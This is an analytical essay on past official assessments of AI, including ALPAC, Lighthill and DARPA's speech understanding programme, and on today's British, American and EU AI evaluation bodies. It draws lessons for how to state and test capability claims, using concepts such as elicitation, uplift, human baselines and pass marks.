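# Lessons from past official assessments of AI promises for today's capability evaluations

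## Past official reviews of AI and the state institutes of today

In an official assessment of artificial intelligence, a government body judges claims about AI, or commissions others to judge them, to inform a public decision. The claims may concern what a system can do, what it will soon be able to do, or what harm it could cause. Research councils have used such assessments to allocate grants, and defence agencies have used them to decide whether to continue a programme. Ministries, regulators and security agencies now use them to decide how to treat commercial products. Government buyers have begun to use them too. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

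Governments have asked for assessments of AI since the 1960s. Most of the early reviews helped them decide whether to fund research, or whether money already spent had been worth it. Today's institutes mostly inform decisions about release, security and regulation, and the developers pay for the research themselves. Committees in the 1960s and 1970s judged a whole field, while today's institutes usually test one frontier model at a time (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day), and often have to do so in the weeks before it goes on sale.

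Errors in the two kinds of decision also have different consequences. A funding review that is too harsh ends careers and delays a technology, while one that is too generous wastes public money. If a state institute underrates a model's capabilities, a dangerous product may reach the public without safeguards. If it overrates them, a useful product may stay off the market or a government may prepare for the wrong threat.

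### The older reviews

The verdict of an assessment may combine a finding, a forecast and a recommendation. In 1966, the US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) delivered all three. It found that machine translation cost more than human translation and read worse, saw no early prospect of improvement, and advised the government to spend its money on linguistics and on aids for human translators. The forecast could prove wrong even if the finding about the machines of 1966 was correct.

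| Review | Year | Sponsor | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC report | 1966 | US science, defence and intelligence agencies, through the National Academy of Sciences | Does machine translation deserve further federal money? | Slower, less accurate and dearer than human translators, with no useful system in sight |
| Speech understanding programme | 1971–76 | DARPA, the US defence research agency | Can a program understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and under 10% error? | One system, Harpy, met the targets; DARPA did not fund the planned successor programme |
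| Lighthill report | 1973 | Britain's Science Research Council | Has British AI research delivered what it promised? | Real gains in automation and in the study of the brain; little from work on intelligent robots |
| Reviews of the Fifth Generation project | Programme 1982–92 | Japan's trade and industry ministry; US agencies sent their own reviewers | Will Japan build intelligent computers and take the lead? | Working parallel machines for logical inference, but few commercial uses |
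| Reviews of the Alvey programme | Programme 1983–88, main evaluation 1991 | Britain's trade ministry and science research council | Did joint research strengthen the British computing industry? | Good research and lasting collaboration, but no clear gain in competitiveness |
| Reviews of the Strategic Computing Initiative | Programme 1983–93 | DARPA | Can a large military programme produce machine intelligence? | Advances in parallel computing and some useful software, but not the intelligence first promised |

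The table covers several types of assessment. ALPAC, a mixed committee, and Lighthill, who came from outside the field, each produced a single report on work that others had done. DARPA set numerical targets for speech understanding at the start and measured the finished systems against them. The three national programmes of the 1980s had no single decisive report. Auditors, hired evaluators, foreign visitors and later historians each judged a part, and the verdicts in the table summarise what they broadly agreed on.

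Some of these verdicts had large effects, but an official verdict is only one input to a decision, and sometimes not the main one. The Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report by Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in AI. According to Bushell, the council chose an outsider with the stated aim of getting an unbiased view, but historians dispute how independent Lighthill was. In DARPA's speech programme, a system passed its test and the funding stopped anyway.

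### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its website, AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test models for dangers to national security and public safety, study ways of making models safer, and brief ministers and allied governments. AISI is therefore part of the government it advises, unlike a committee of outside academics that reports once and dissolves.

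The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. An Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart suggests that its annual budget is roughly $80 million. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government promised it a further £120 million (about $161 million) in October 2026. That would cover about two years of spending at the earlier rate.

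Despite its funding, AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. But a 17-day interruption of British access to new models in autumn 2026 showed that this voluntary arrangement is fragile.

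AISI also has influence through its tools. Its staff wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent testers use. Shared software makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test, whereas no one could readily repeat Lighthill's judgments. But a flaw in the framework could affect several countries' results at once.

### The American centre at NIST

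The US counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name still used in most of the literature. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

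The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new term can mislead because, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. In recent American government documents, "SI" refers to the ordinary commercial systems that the same offices called AI a few months earlier, so the label is not evidence of what those systems can do.

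CAISI's tasks are wider than AISI's in one respect and narrower in another. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty with no British equivalent. Readers of its evaluations should know that the centre both tests American products and advocates for their makers.

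Like AISI, the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot require them to provide a model. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). In early November 2026 it had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. The same report described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, but the halt was not total. NIST's list of the centre's output includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and the centre published new draft guidance in late November.

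The centre is also no longer the only American body that judges frontier models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build secret benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary. Critics at the Federation object that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. By comparison, ALPAC's members had more than two years, and their report was public.

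### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission put the staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. The staff is mixed because the AI Office is part of a regulator, while AISI and CAISI are mainly testing and research organisations. A poor result in one of the AI Office's evaluations can lead to an order or a fine.

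The duties of model providers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code where necessary. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the EU market. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary arithmetic operations. Legislators chose this measure of computing effort as a rough stand-in for capability.

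The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. This is the sharpest legal contrast with Britain and the United States, where a developer can legally decline a test.

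### The vocabulary of evaluation

Hype is a claim about AI's abilities, benefits or dangers that is stronger than its evidence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. At the time, the best programs proved simple theorems and played weak chess. Counter-hype is a dismissal that is stronger than its evidence, such as concluding that chatbots can do no useful mathematics because one miscounted the letters in a word. Both terms depend on the evidence available when the claim is made, so a forecast that comes true decades later may still have been hype.

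A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, not what it usually does or what harm follows. In one such test, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A government can use this result to estimate how long it has before a newly observed skill becomes available to everyone, but not how many people will use that skill for crime.

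Many capability evaluations are automated benchmarks, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. They are inexpensive to repeat, but consistent practice is only beginning to emerge, as NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026.

A benchmark score means little without a standard of comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same task. Suppose a model repairs 60 of 100 software faults. That is a weak result if professional programmers with the same tools and a full working day repair 90, but a strong one if they repair 40. The choice of people matters as much as their score, because students working for twenty minutes would set a much lower baseline.

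Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. It can reverse a test's result. If a model solves a hacking puzzle in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The true figure may be lower, because models tend to repeat their mistakes and real attempts are rarely independent. Still, an attacker who can make 50 attempts has a chance of success closer to 92% than to 5%.

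Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the means they already had. To measure it, an experimenter might give 100 novices a laboratory task with ordinary internet search and another 100 the same task with search and a chatbot. If 20 succeed in the first group and 35 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.75. If 35 succeed in both, there is no measurable uplift, even if the chatbot's answers look expert. Officials assessing danger often need to know the uplift, but it is harder to obtain than a benchmark score because it requires human volunteers, time and a fair control group. American officials are still working out how to measure it well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared as a first public draft on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

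## Stating the claim so that a test can settle it

In January 1974, halfway through DARPA's speech understanding programme, the RAND Corporation gave the agency a report titled *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication* (Turn, 1974). It forecast that current research would make talking to computers technically and economically feasible "in a few years". This combines two predictions, because a machine could manage the task without anyone gaining by using it. The forecast specified no vocabulary, price or year, so nobody could have marked it right or wrong in 1977.

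### Four kinds of claim

A promise about AI can combine as many as four kinds of claim: what a system does now, what it will do by some date, whether it is useful, and whether it is dangerous. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Claims about present ability are the easiest to settle, since a tester can set the system the task and count the successes. The difficulty is usually in how the claim is worded. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what is being claimed, what the testers measured, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct such as intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. A high score in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but does little to show that the model is intelligent.

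No test run today can settle a forecast. The evidence has to come from past trends, an explanation of why they will continue, and the forecaster's record. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) count three assumptions behind a safety test of an existing model and seven behind a forecast about later models. One of the seven is that a milder skill will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for someone to act on the warning. Barnett and Thiergart found no track record of such forecasts that evaluators could rely on.

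A claim that a system is useful needs a comparison with whatever people already use, including the time and money spent correcting the system's mistakes, because a system can pass every accuracy test and still be slower or more expensive than using a keyboard.

A claim of danger needs to explain how the skill would lead to damage, including who would use it, against what, and what would stop them. Testers usually work with harmless substitutes for the real task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a substitute is reassuring only if the harm is impossible without the skill that the substitute measures and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

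### Pierce's attack on speech research

John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories research executive who had chaired ALPAC, attacked the whole field of speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. He judged in the letter's abstract (reproduced in IEEE slides, 2021) that general-purpose recognition was far away, and he suggested that researchers ask what they could expect to accomplish.

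Much of Pierce's letter is abuse. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of a leading speech researcher at IBM, quotes Pierce comparing the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. But Pierce also criticized the field's methods. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that either did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from it. In his words, "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." His complaint amounts to saying that the research was untestable because nobody had stated beforehand what would count as failure.

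Pierce's own forecast was not much easier to test. He claimed that no machine could type out general speech unless its intelligence and knowledge of English were comparable to a native speaker's, but the quoted passages give no way to measure either. Without a measure, he could attribute any success to the machine having that knowledge and any failure to its lacking it.

Liberman considers the letter even more destructive than the ALPAC report. He writes that most American groups outside IBM retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words, or stayed out of the field. This is a little hard to reconcile with DARPA's decision, about two years later, to fund five years of work on connected speech, although DARPA did ask for targets first.

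### The targets of 1971

The agency asked a study group led by Carnegie Mellon University's Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, to assess feasibility. The group first considered a specification that called for a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken over a telephone-quality line, by 1973, and rejected it. *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history from KubeDojo, quotes the group's report: "Three years is not enough time". The group thought five years offered "a reasonable chance of success" with an easier specification.

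*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the easier goals. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American, in a quiet room with a good microphone. It should handle 1,000 words within "a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task", and make semantic errors in fewer than 10% of sentences.

Semantic error is a lenient measure because it ignores wrong words that don't change the meaning. If a program that searches a library mistakes "the" for "a" but still runs the right search, the sentence counts as correct. At the end of 1976, Hearsay-II, one of two systems from Carnegie Mellon, got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but the meaning wrong in only 9%. With a 10% limit on errors, it would have passed a test of meaning but failed a word-for-word test.

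The group also specified speed without tying it to the computers of 1971. It asked for an answer in a few times the length of the utterance, on a machine that could carry out 100 million instructions a second. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, converts this into about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A team with a slow computer could therefore meet the target if its program stayed within that number, even if the wait was long. At one million instructions a second, for example, a program that needed 28 million instructions to process one second of speech would take 28 seconds to do it.

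Other goals were less precise. The group did not say how many speakers counted as "many" or how much tuning to each voice counted as "slight", and it gave no measure for "graceful interaction" with the user. It also promised only "a moderate chance of success", which no single outcome could contradict.

### The results of 1976

The table gives the goals and the results at the programme's official end in September 1976. Erman and colleagues reproduce the figures from a later review of the programme by Lea and Shoup.

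| | Goal | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | Bolt Beranek and Newman | System Development Corporation |
| Task | Highly constrained | Document search | Document search | Travel planning | Data retrieval |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Speakers | Many | 3 men, 2 women | 1 man | 3 men | 1 man |
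| Test sentences | Not set | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Training sentences per speaker | "Slight tuning" | 20 | 20 | None | None |
| Average number of allowed next words | Not set | 33 | 33 or 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% | 9% or 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | About 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Hearsay-II has two entries in some rows because its developers tried it with a tighter and a looser grammar. A fifth system, from the Stanford Research Institute, is missing because it ran only with a simulated front end.

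Harpy made errors of meaning in about nine of its 184 sentences. If its true error rate had been 10% and the errors were independent, it would have done this well only about once in a hundred tests, so the sample was large enough to support the pass.

Hearsay-II's 9% is much weaker evidence because it comes from two errors in 22 sentences. A system that misunderstood one sentence in five would do at least as well about 15% of the time. Reddy, whose group built both systems, reports a 16% semantic error for Hearsay-II with the same simple grammar, measured on about 100 sentences from its training data. The 10% limit falls between the two figures, so whether Hearsay-II met it depends on which sentences one counts. Newell's group had not set a minimum number of test sentences.

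### Whether Harpy met the targets

According to Reddy, Harpy met the original goals and exceeded some of them, making this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Erman and colleagues call Harpy the only system that clearly met the specification. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the programme's steering committee reported 91% sentence accuracy for five speakers. The resulting 9% sentence error is higher than the 5% semantic error, as one would expect if the committee counted a sentence as wrong whenever any word was wrong.

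These judges were not independent. Reddy belonged to the study group that set the targets, led the laboratory that met them and sat on the steering committee. He also co-wrote the Erman paper. Their lack of independence matters less because anyone could compare the results with goals the group had written down five years earlier.

The dispute is about how much the pass was worth. Harpy's developers had compiled every sentence its grammar allowed into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computer time. The program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, so it could never recognise a sentence outside the grammar, however clearly spoken. The goals permitted this because they specified an artificial syntax. But they set no minimum for the number of words the grammar had to allow at each point, and much of the difficulty of recognising speech depends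 on that number.

A small calculation shows how much. Suppose that a recogniser compares each spoken word with all the words that the grammar allows next, and that every wrong candidate has the same small, independent chance of beating the right one. Harpy had 33 candidates on average, 32 of them wrong, and understood 95% of its sentences. If a looser grammar allows b words at each point, the number of wrong candidates grows by a factor of (b − 1)/32. For sentences of the same length, the share that the recogniser gets right becomes

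0.95^((b − 1)/32).

With the 105 allowed words of the SDC grammar, the exponent is 3.25 and the share correct falls to about 85%, an error rate of about 15%. With HWIM's 196 words, the error rate is about 27%. If any of the 1,011 words could follow any other, it would be about 80%. The same recogniser, with the same vocabulary, would miss the 10% target once its grammar allowed about 67 next words, twice Harpy's number.

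Real words are not equally easy to confuse, so this is only a rough guide, but an experiment with Hearsay-II is consistent with it. Erman and colleagues tried several grammars and vocabularies on 34 sentences. With 250 words and a tight grammar, Hearsay-II misunderstood two sentences. Quadrupling the vocabulary raised this to four, and loosening the grammar instead raised it to seven.

The experiment also shows that the average number of allowed next words is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the test sentences, the loosest of the 250-word grammars allowed 27 next words on average and the 1,011-word grammar allowed 36, yet the system made more errors with the smaller grammar. The developers attributed this to the larger grammar offering most of its choices at a few points in a sentence, while the smaller one spread them throughout. A target that fixed only the average would therefore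 still have left a team some room to choose an easy language.

HWIM and the SDC system did worse than the calculation predicts, so their looser grammars probably explain only part of their failure. They also had no training sentences from their speakers, and HWIM's developers had reorganised it late in the programme. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were tested on the same task and data, and Erman and colleagues warn that comparing the systems is extremely difficult.

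It seems fairest to say that Harpy met the targets, but that they described something much narrower than "speech understanding" suggests. In Stanford HAI's terms, Harpy met the criterion, but the 1971 goals could not have settled whether it had the construct, speech understanding.

### What DARPA did with the result

DARPA's decision not to fund the planned successor does not necessarily contradict the pass, because the targets specified what the system had to do and by when, but not how useful it had to be. According to KubeDojo, Carnegie Mellon put the processing cost at about five dollars per sentence. No one had set a price that a military or commercial user would pay, or compared using the system with typing the same query.

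There was also reason to doubt that the method would extend to freer speech. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's network to grow very large as the task language became more complex, though they noted that falling computer costs would help. Even simple changes in conditions raised error rates. The original wish had been for a system that handled 10,000 words over a telephone. On strings of spoken digits, Reddy reports a word error rate of 2% when the system knew the speaker's voice, 7% when it used general templates for 20 speakers, and up to 11% over a telephone.

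Charles Wayne began a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986. According to Liberman, every research group received the same task, the same training and test material, and an automatic scoring method that the organisers had fixed in advance. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could enter the field more easily, and sponsors could see slow progress in years when there was no product to show.

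Newell's group had already asked for public data in 1971, warning that without it "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis". The teams of 1976 mostly chose their own tasks and speakers, so it is still impossible to say how much worse HWIM was than Harpy. Wayne's programme addressed this problem by scoring systems on shared data. This also answered Pierce, because such a score makes even an unsuccessful system an experiment.

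### One word in Anthropic's threshold

The programme's forecast had a deadline, so it could eventually be checked. Some current safety rules instead use forecasts to trigger action before the predicted event happens. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI accelerates. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one.

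In an amended share-registration filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

If the rule said "and" instead of "or", those grounds would no longer be enough. With the same models and evidence, Anthropic could have reported that it was still below the threshold, unless it also accepted the speed-up that METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated five days earlier. A reader who sees only the headline that Anthropic has crossed its threshold may well take it for a measurement of what current models do.

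There is a good case for including expected acceleration, because a rule triggered only by observed acceleration can take effect only after it has begun, perhaps too late to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart note that safety plans of this type rely on a gap between the warning sign and the danger, and that nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

Outsiders cannot check an expectation by repeating it, as they can with a measurement, so whoever holds the expectation decides the verdict. In November 2026 this favoured caution, but a developer that wanted to avoid a precaution could use the same freedom to lower its expectation. The rule would be easier to check if it named the forecaster, a probability and a period. It could apply, for instance, when a named panel judges that there is an even chance of the pace of progress doubling within twelve months.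 One forecast would still prove little, and outsiders would need a series of them to tell whether events the panel gave an even chance happened about half the time.

### A checklist for writing a claim

Suppose a minister hears that AI can now do a junior programmer's job. Six things need to be written down before anyone tests that claim.

- Task: A job is too broad to score, so pick a part of it that has a countable result, such as repairing reported faults in existing software. Any verdict then applies to that part only.
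- Conditions: State the tools, time, money and number of attempts, and whatever narrows the system's choices. Telling a model which file contains the fault may help it as much as a tight grammar helped Harpy.
- Comparator: Name the people or the older method that the system has to match, working under the same conditions. The speech targets had no comparator, and so a pass could not show that anyone should use the system.
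- Pass mark: Give a number and a sample large enough to support it. With 200 faults and a pass mark of 120, a model that can repair only half of such faults would pass by luck about three times in a thousand. With ten faults and a pass mark of six, it would pass more than a third of the time.
- Date: Say when the test will take place and which version of the system it will cover. If the claim is a forecast, add a probability.
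- Who decides: Choose someone with no stake in the result to draw the sample, keep it secret until the test, and rule on disputed answers.

The minister's claim might then read: "By 30 June 2027, the named model will repair at least 120 of 200 faults in software that the model's developer has never seen, with one attempt and eight hours per fault. It will also repair at least as many as the median of ten first-year programmers with the same tools and time. An outside laboratory will choose the faults and count the repairs."

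## Choosing what to compare the system with: the ALPAC report

DARPA's 1971 speech targets did not require the finished system to beat any alternative. Five years earlier, the ALPAC committee had compared machine translation with human translation on readability, editing effort, delay and cost, without setting a pass mark. Machine translation did worse in most of these comparisons, but how much worse, and in one case whether it did worse at all, depended on which human translators the committee chose.

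### What counted as machine translation

*Language and Machines*, the committee's 1966 National Academy of Sciences report, defines machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to "useful target text", with no human translating or editing. The committee concluded that, by this definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and there was no immediate prospect of it. Its main evidence was that the developers themselves relied on human editors. Georgetown University's project still needed them in 1962, after eight years of work, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division also used editors on the output of its translation computer in Ohio.

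Much depends on the word "useful", but the committee gave no test for it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a version of the Georgetown system and gave its scientists the unedited output. According to a survey of the field by Josselson (1971), they got a translation in one week, compared with four to six weeks from an outside agency, and almost all the users who gave an opinion were favourable. The laboratory had not measured quality rigorously, and people who choose to use a service tend to like it. Still, it was running a descendant of the same system in 1977, when Jordan (1977) described the translations as inexpensive, fast and highly useful, though lacking in literary quality. Unedited output apparently was useful to scientists who knew the subject and wanted a paper quickly.

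The committee also set out two grounds for spending public money on research. An agency could support work that was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to its mission, or work that clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. The committee judged that agencies had funded machine translation mostly on the second, practical ground, so it evaluated machine translation that way. It applied the first, scientific ground to computational linguistics, for which its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year. A group that had learned a great deal about Russian grammar could therefore fail ALPAC's test for machine translation and still deserve a grant for computational linguistics.

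### Translators without enough work

A machine that does a job badly may still be worth having if no person is available to do it, so the committee checked whether translators were in short supply and found a surplus. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent work to specialists translating at home, had about 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one.

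Forty-five information offices had told a committee of Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to ask them why they were short of translators. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the problem, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. Only one reported a lack of qualified people. ALPAC concluded that agencies had a budget problem, which research on computers would not solve.

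This argument is incomplete because the figures show that there were enough translators to meet demand at 1964 prices, but not how much more people would have read if translation had cost a third as much. The committee had some evidence that lower prices would increase demand, since one programme that supplied free translations received requests for five times what it could produce. It dismissed this because demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable. That is a reasonable objection when the price is zero, but it doesn't settle how much demand there would be at a low price.

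### How well people could read the output

The committee took its reading results from an early version of Orr and Small's *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (1967). Orr and Small gave 384 graduate students translated Russian journal articles from the students' own fields. The articles came as conventional human translations, raw output from the Air Force's computer, or edited versions of that output. Every student read roughly a third of the material in each form and answered multiple-choice questions with the text at hand.

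In physics, readers of unedited machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and the committee put their comprehension 29% lower. Editing reduced these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%, respectively. The table also gives results for the earth sciences and, in its last row, the figures Orr and Small later published.

| Loss compared with human translation | Physics, raw | Physics, edited | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, edited |
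|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Speed | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| "Comprehension", as ALPAC gave it | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |
| Correct answers per ten minutes, as published | 29% | 13% | 32% | 15% |

In physics, the committee's comprehension figure matches the published loss in correct answers per ten minutes, a rate that already combines accuracy with speed (0.905 × 0.786 = 0.711, or a loss of 29%). The committee thus listed the losses in accuracy and speed, then listed their combined effect as if it were a third loss. Physicists answered 76% of the questions correctly from raw output and 84% from a human translation, so the 29% doesn't mean that they missed nearly a third of the content. For earth sciences, the committee's last figure doesn't match the published one in either column, perhaps because the committee was working from a preliminary report.

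Two features of the design favoured the human versions. A specialist who read Russian had checked and corrected each of them, so the test compared the machine output with better translations than agencies usually bought. The test writer also based the questions on the human versions, and so probably echoed some of their wording. Guessing, however, made the gap look smaller. A student who guessed at every question would get about a quarter right. If students guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, raw output reduced what physicists actually knew by about 14%, rather than the 10% their scores showed. Orr and Small called the raw output "surprisingly good" and suggested that training people to read it might be cheaper than editing it.

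John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist and committee member, measured translation quality sentence by sentence. His experiment, described in full in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), used 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics, each in three human and three machine translations. Eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read Russian well rated the translations. No rater saw more than one translation of the same sentence, and the sentences appeared in random order.

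The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 for "hopelessly unintelligible" to 9 for ordinary, well-written prose. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. After scoring a sentence, the rater saw the Russian original, or a careful English version of it, and judged from 0 to 9 how much this added to what the translation had conveyed. A high score meant the translation had lost or distorted a great deal.

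The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 means that a reader can grasp the general idea only after considerable study. The translations ranked in almost the same order on fidelity. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a salesman or a critic could have picked examples to support either case. The comparison included both quick and careful human work. The translation that scored 8.21 was one its translator had dictated quickly, and it did about as well as the careful published version, which scored 8.30.

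Carroll's scale was an advance because a later team could apply it to a better machine. But his raters saw each sentence alone, whereas someone reading a whole article can often work out from the paragraph what a garbled sentence must mean. This may be one reason why his raters spent about twice as long on machine sentences as on human ones, while Orr and Small's physicists needed only 27% more time with raw machine output. Both measurements include more than reading time, since Carroll's raters also had to rate each sentence and the physicists had to answer questions. The committee used Carroll's figure to work out costs, and this choice affected the result.

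### Editors and glossaries

To test whether correcting rough machine output was faster than translating from scratch, the committee asked 23 translators to translate one passage of the cybernetics book and edit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. Twelve were faster at editing and eleven were slower.

The four fastest translators lost 34% of their output when they edited, while the four slowest gained 37%, a difference that can't be seen in the average. Some of this is probably chance, since someone who happens to do unusually well on one passage will tend to do worse on the next. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the machine's value depended on the user's skill. The translators' own impressions were a poor guide to how much the machine helped them. Eleven said they would edit for a lower rate per word than they charged for translating,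 but ten of them would have earned less for the same hours.

John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, thinks the committee reported this experiment unfairly. He notes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the results were inconclusive: eight translators found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. Yet in the main report the committee quotes at length a physicist who had found editing at least as much work as translating from scratch. The criticism seems right, although the committee also says that editing took as long as translation.

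The committee judged a trial by the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim much more favourably. Translators there underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed the German equivalents in the order they appeared. One translator worked with this glossary alone, while another had ordinary dictionaries, a technical library and access to experts. They then swapped methods for a second text, and another pair repeated the procedure with two new texts. Translators using conventional aids took 66% longer on average, so the glossary saved about 40% of their time. Translators also made a third fewer errors with the glossary.

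Exchanging the methods was good design because it kept a gifted translator from deciding the result. But the trial used only four translators, and the system's owners ran it. If a machine-translation company had offered the same evidence, the committee would probably have asked for more.

### What a thousand words cost

The committee argued that the government should choose its method of translation by the cost of a particular result. The main report lists four prices, three for 1,000 Russian words and the fourth, from JPRS, for 1,000 English words. A Russian text grows by about 35% in English, which has articles and other small words that Russian lacks. The JPRS price of $16 is therefore equivalent to about $21.60 for 1,000 Russian words (16 × 1.35).

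| Method | Price quoted | Price per 1,000 Russian words | Includes overhead? | Machine-aided translation is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-aided, Air Force | $36 | $36 | No | |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | $40 | No | 10% cheaper |
| Outside contractors | $33 | $33 | Yes | 9% dearer |
| JPRS | $16 | $21.60 | Yes | 67% dearer |

After conversion to the same units, the machine cost two-thirds more than JPRS, though anyone who overlooked the units would think it cost more than twice as much. The true gap was wider than two-thirds, because the $36 leaves out overhead and the price of the equipment.

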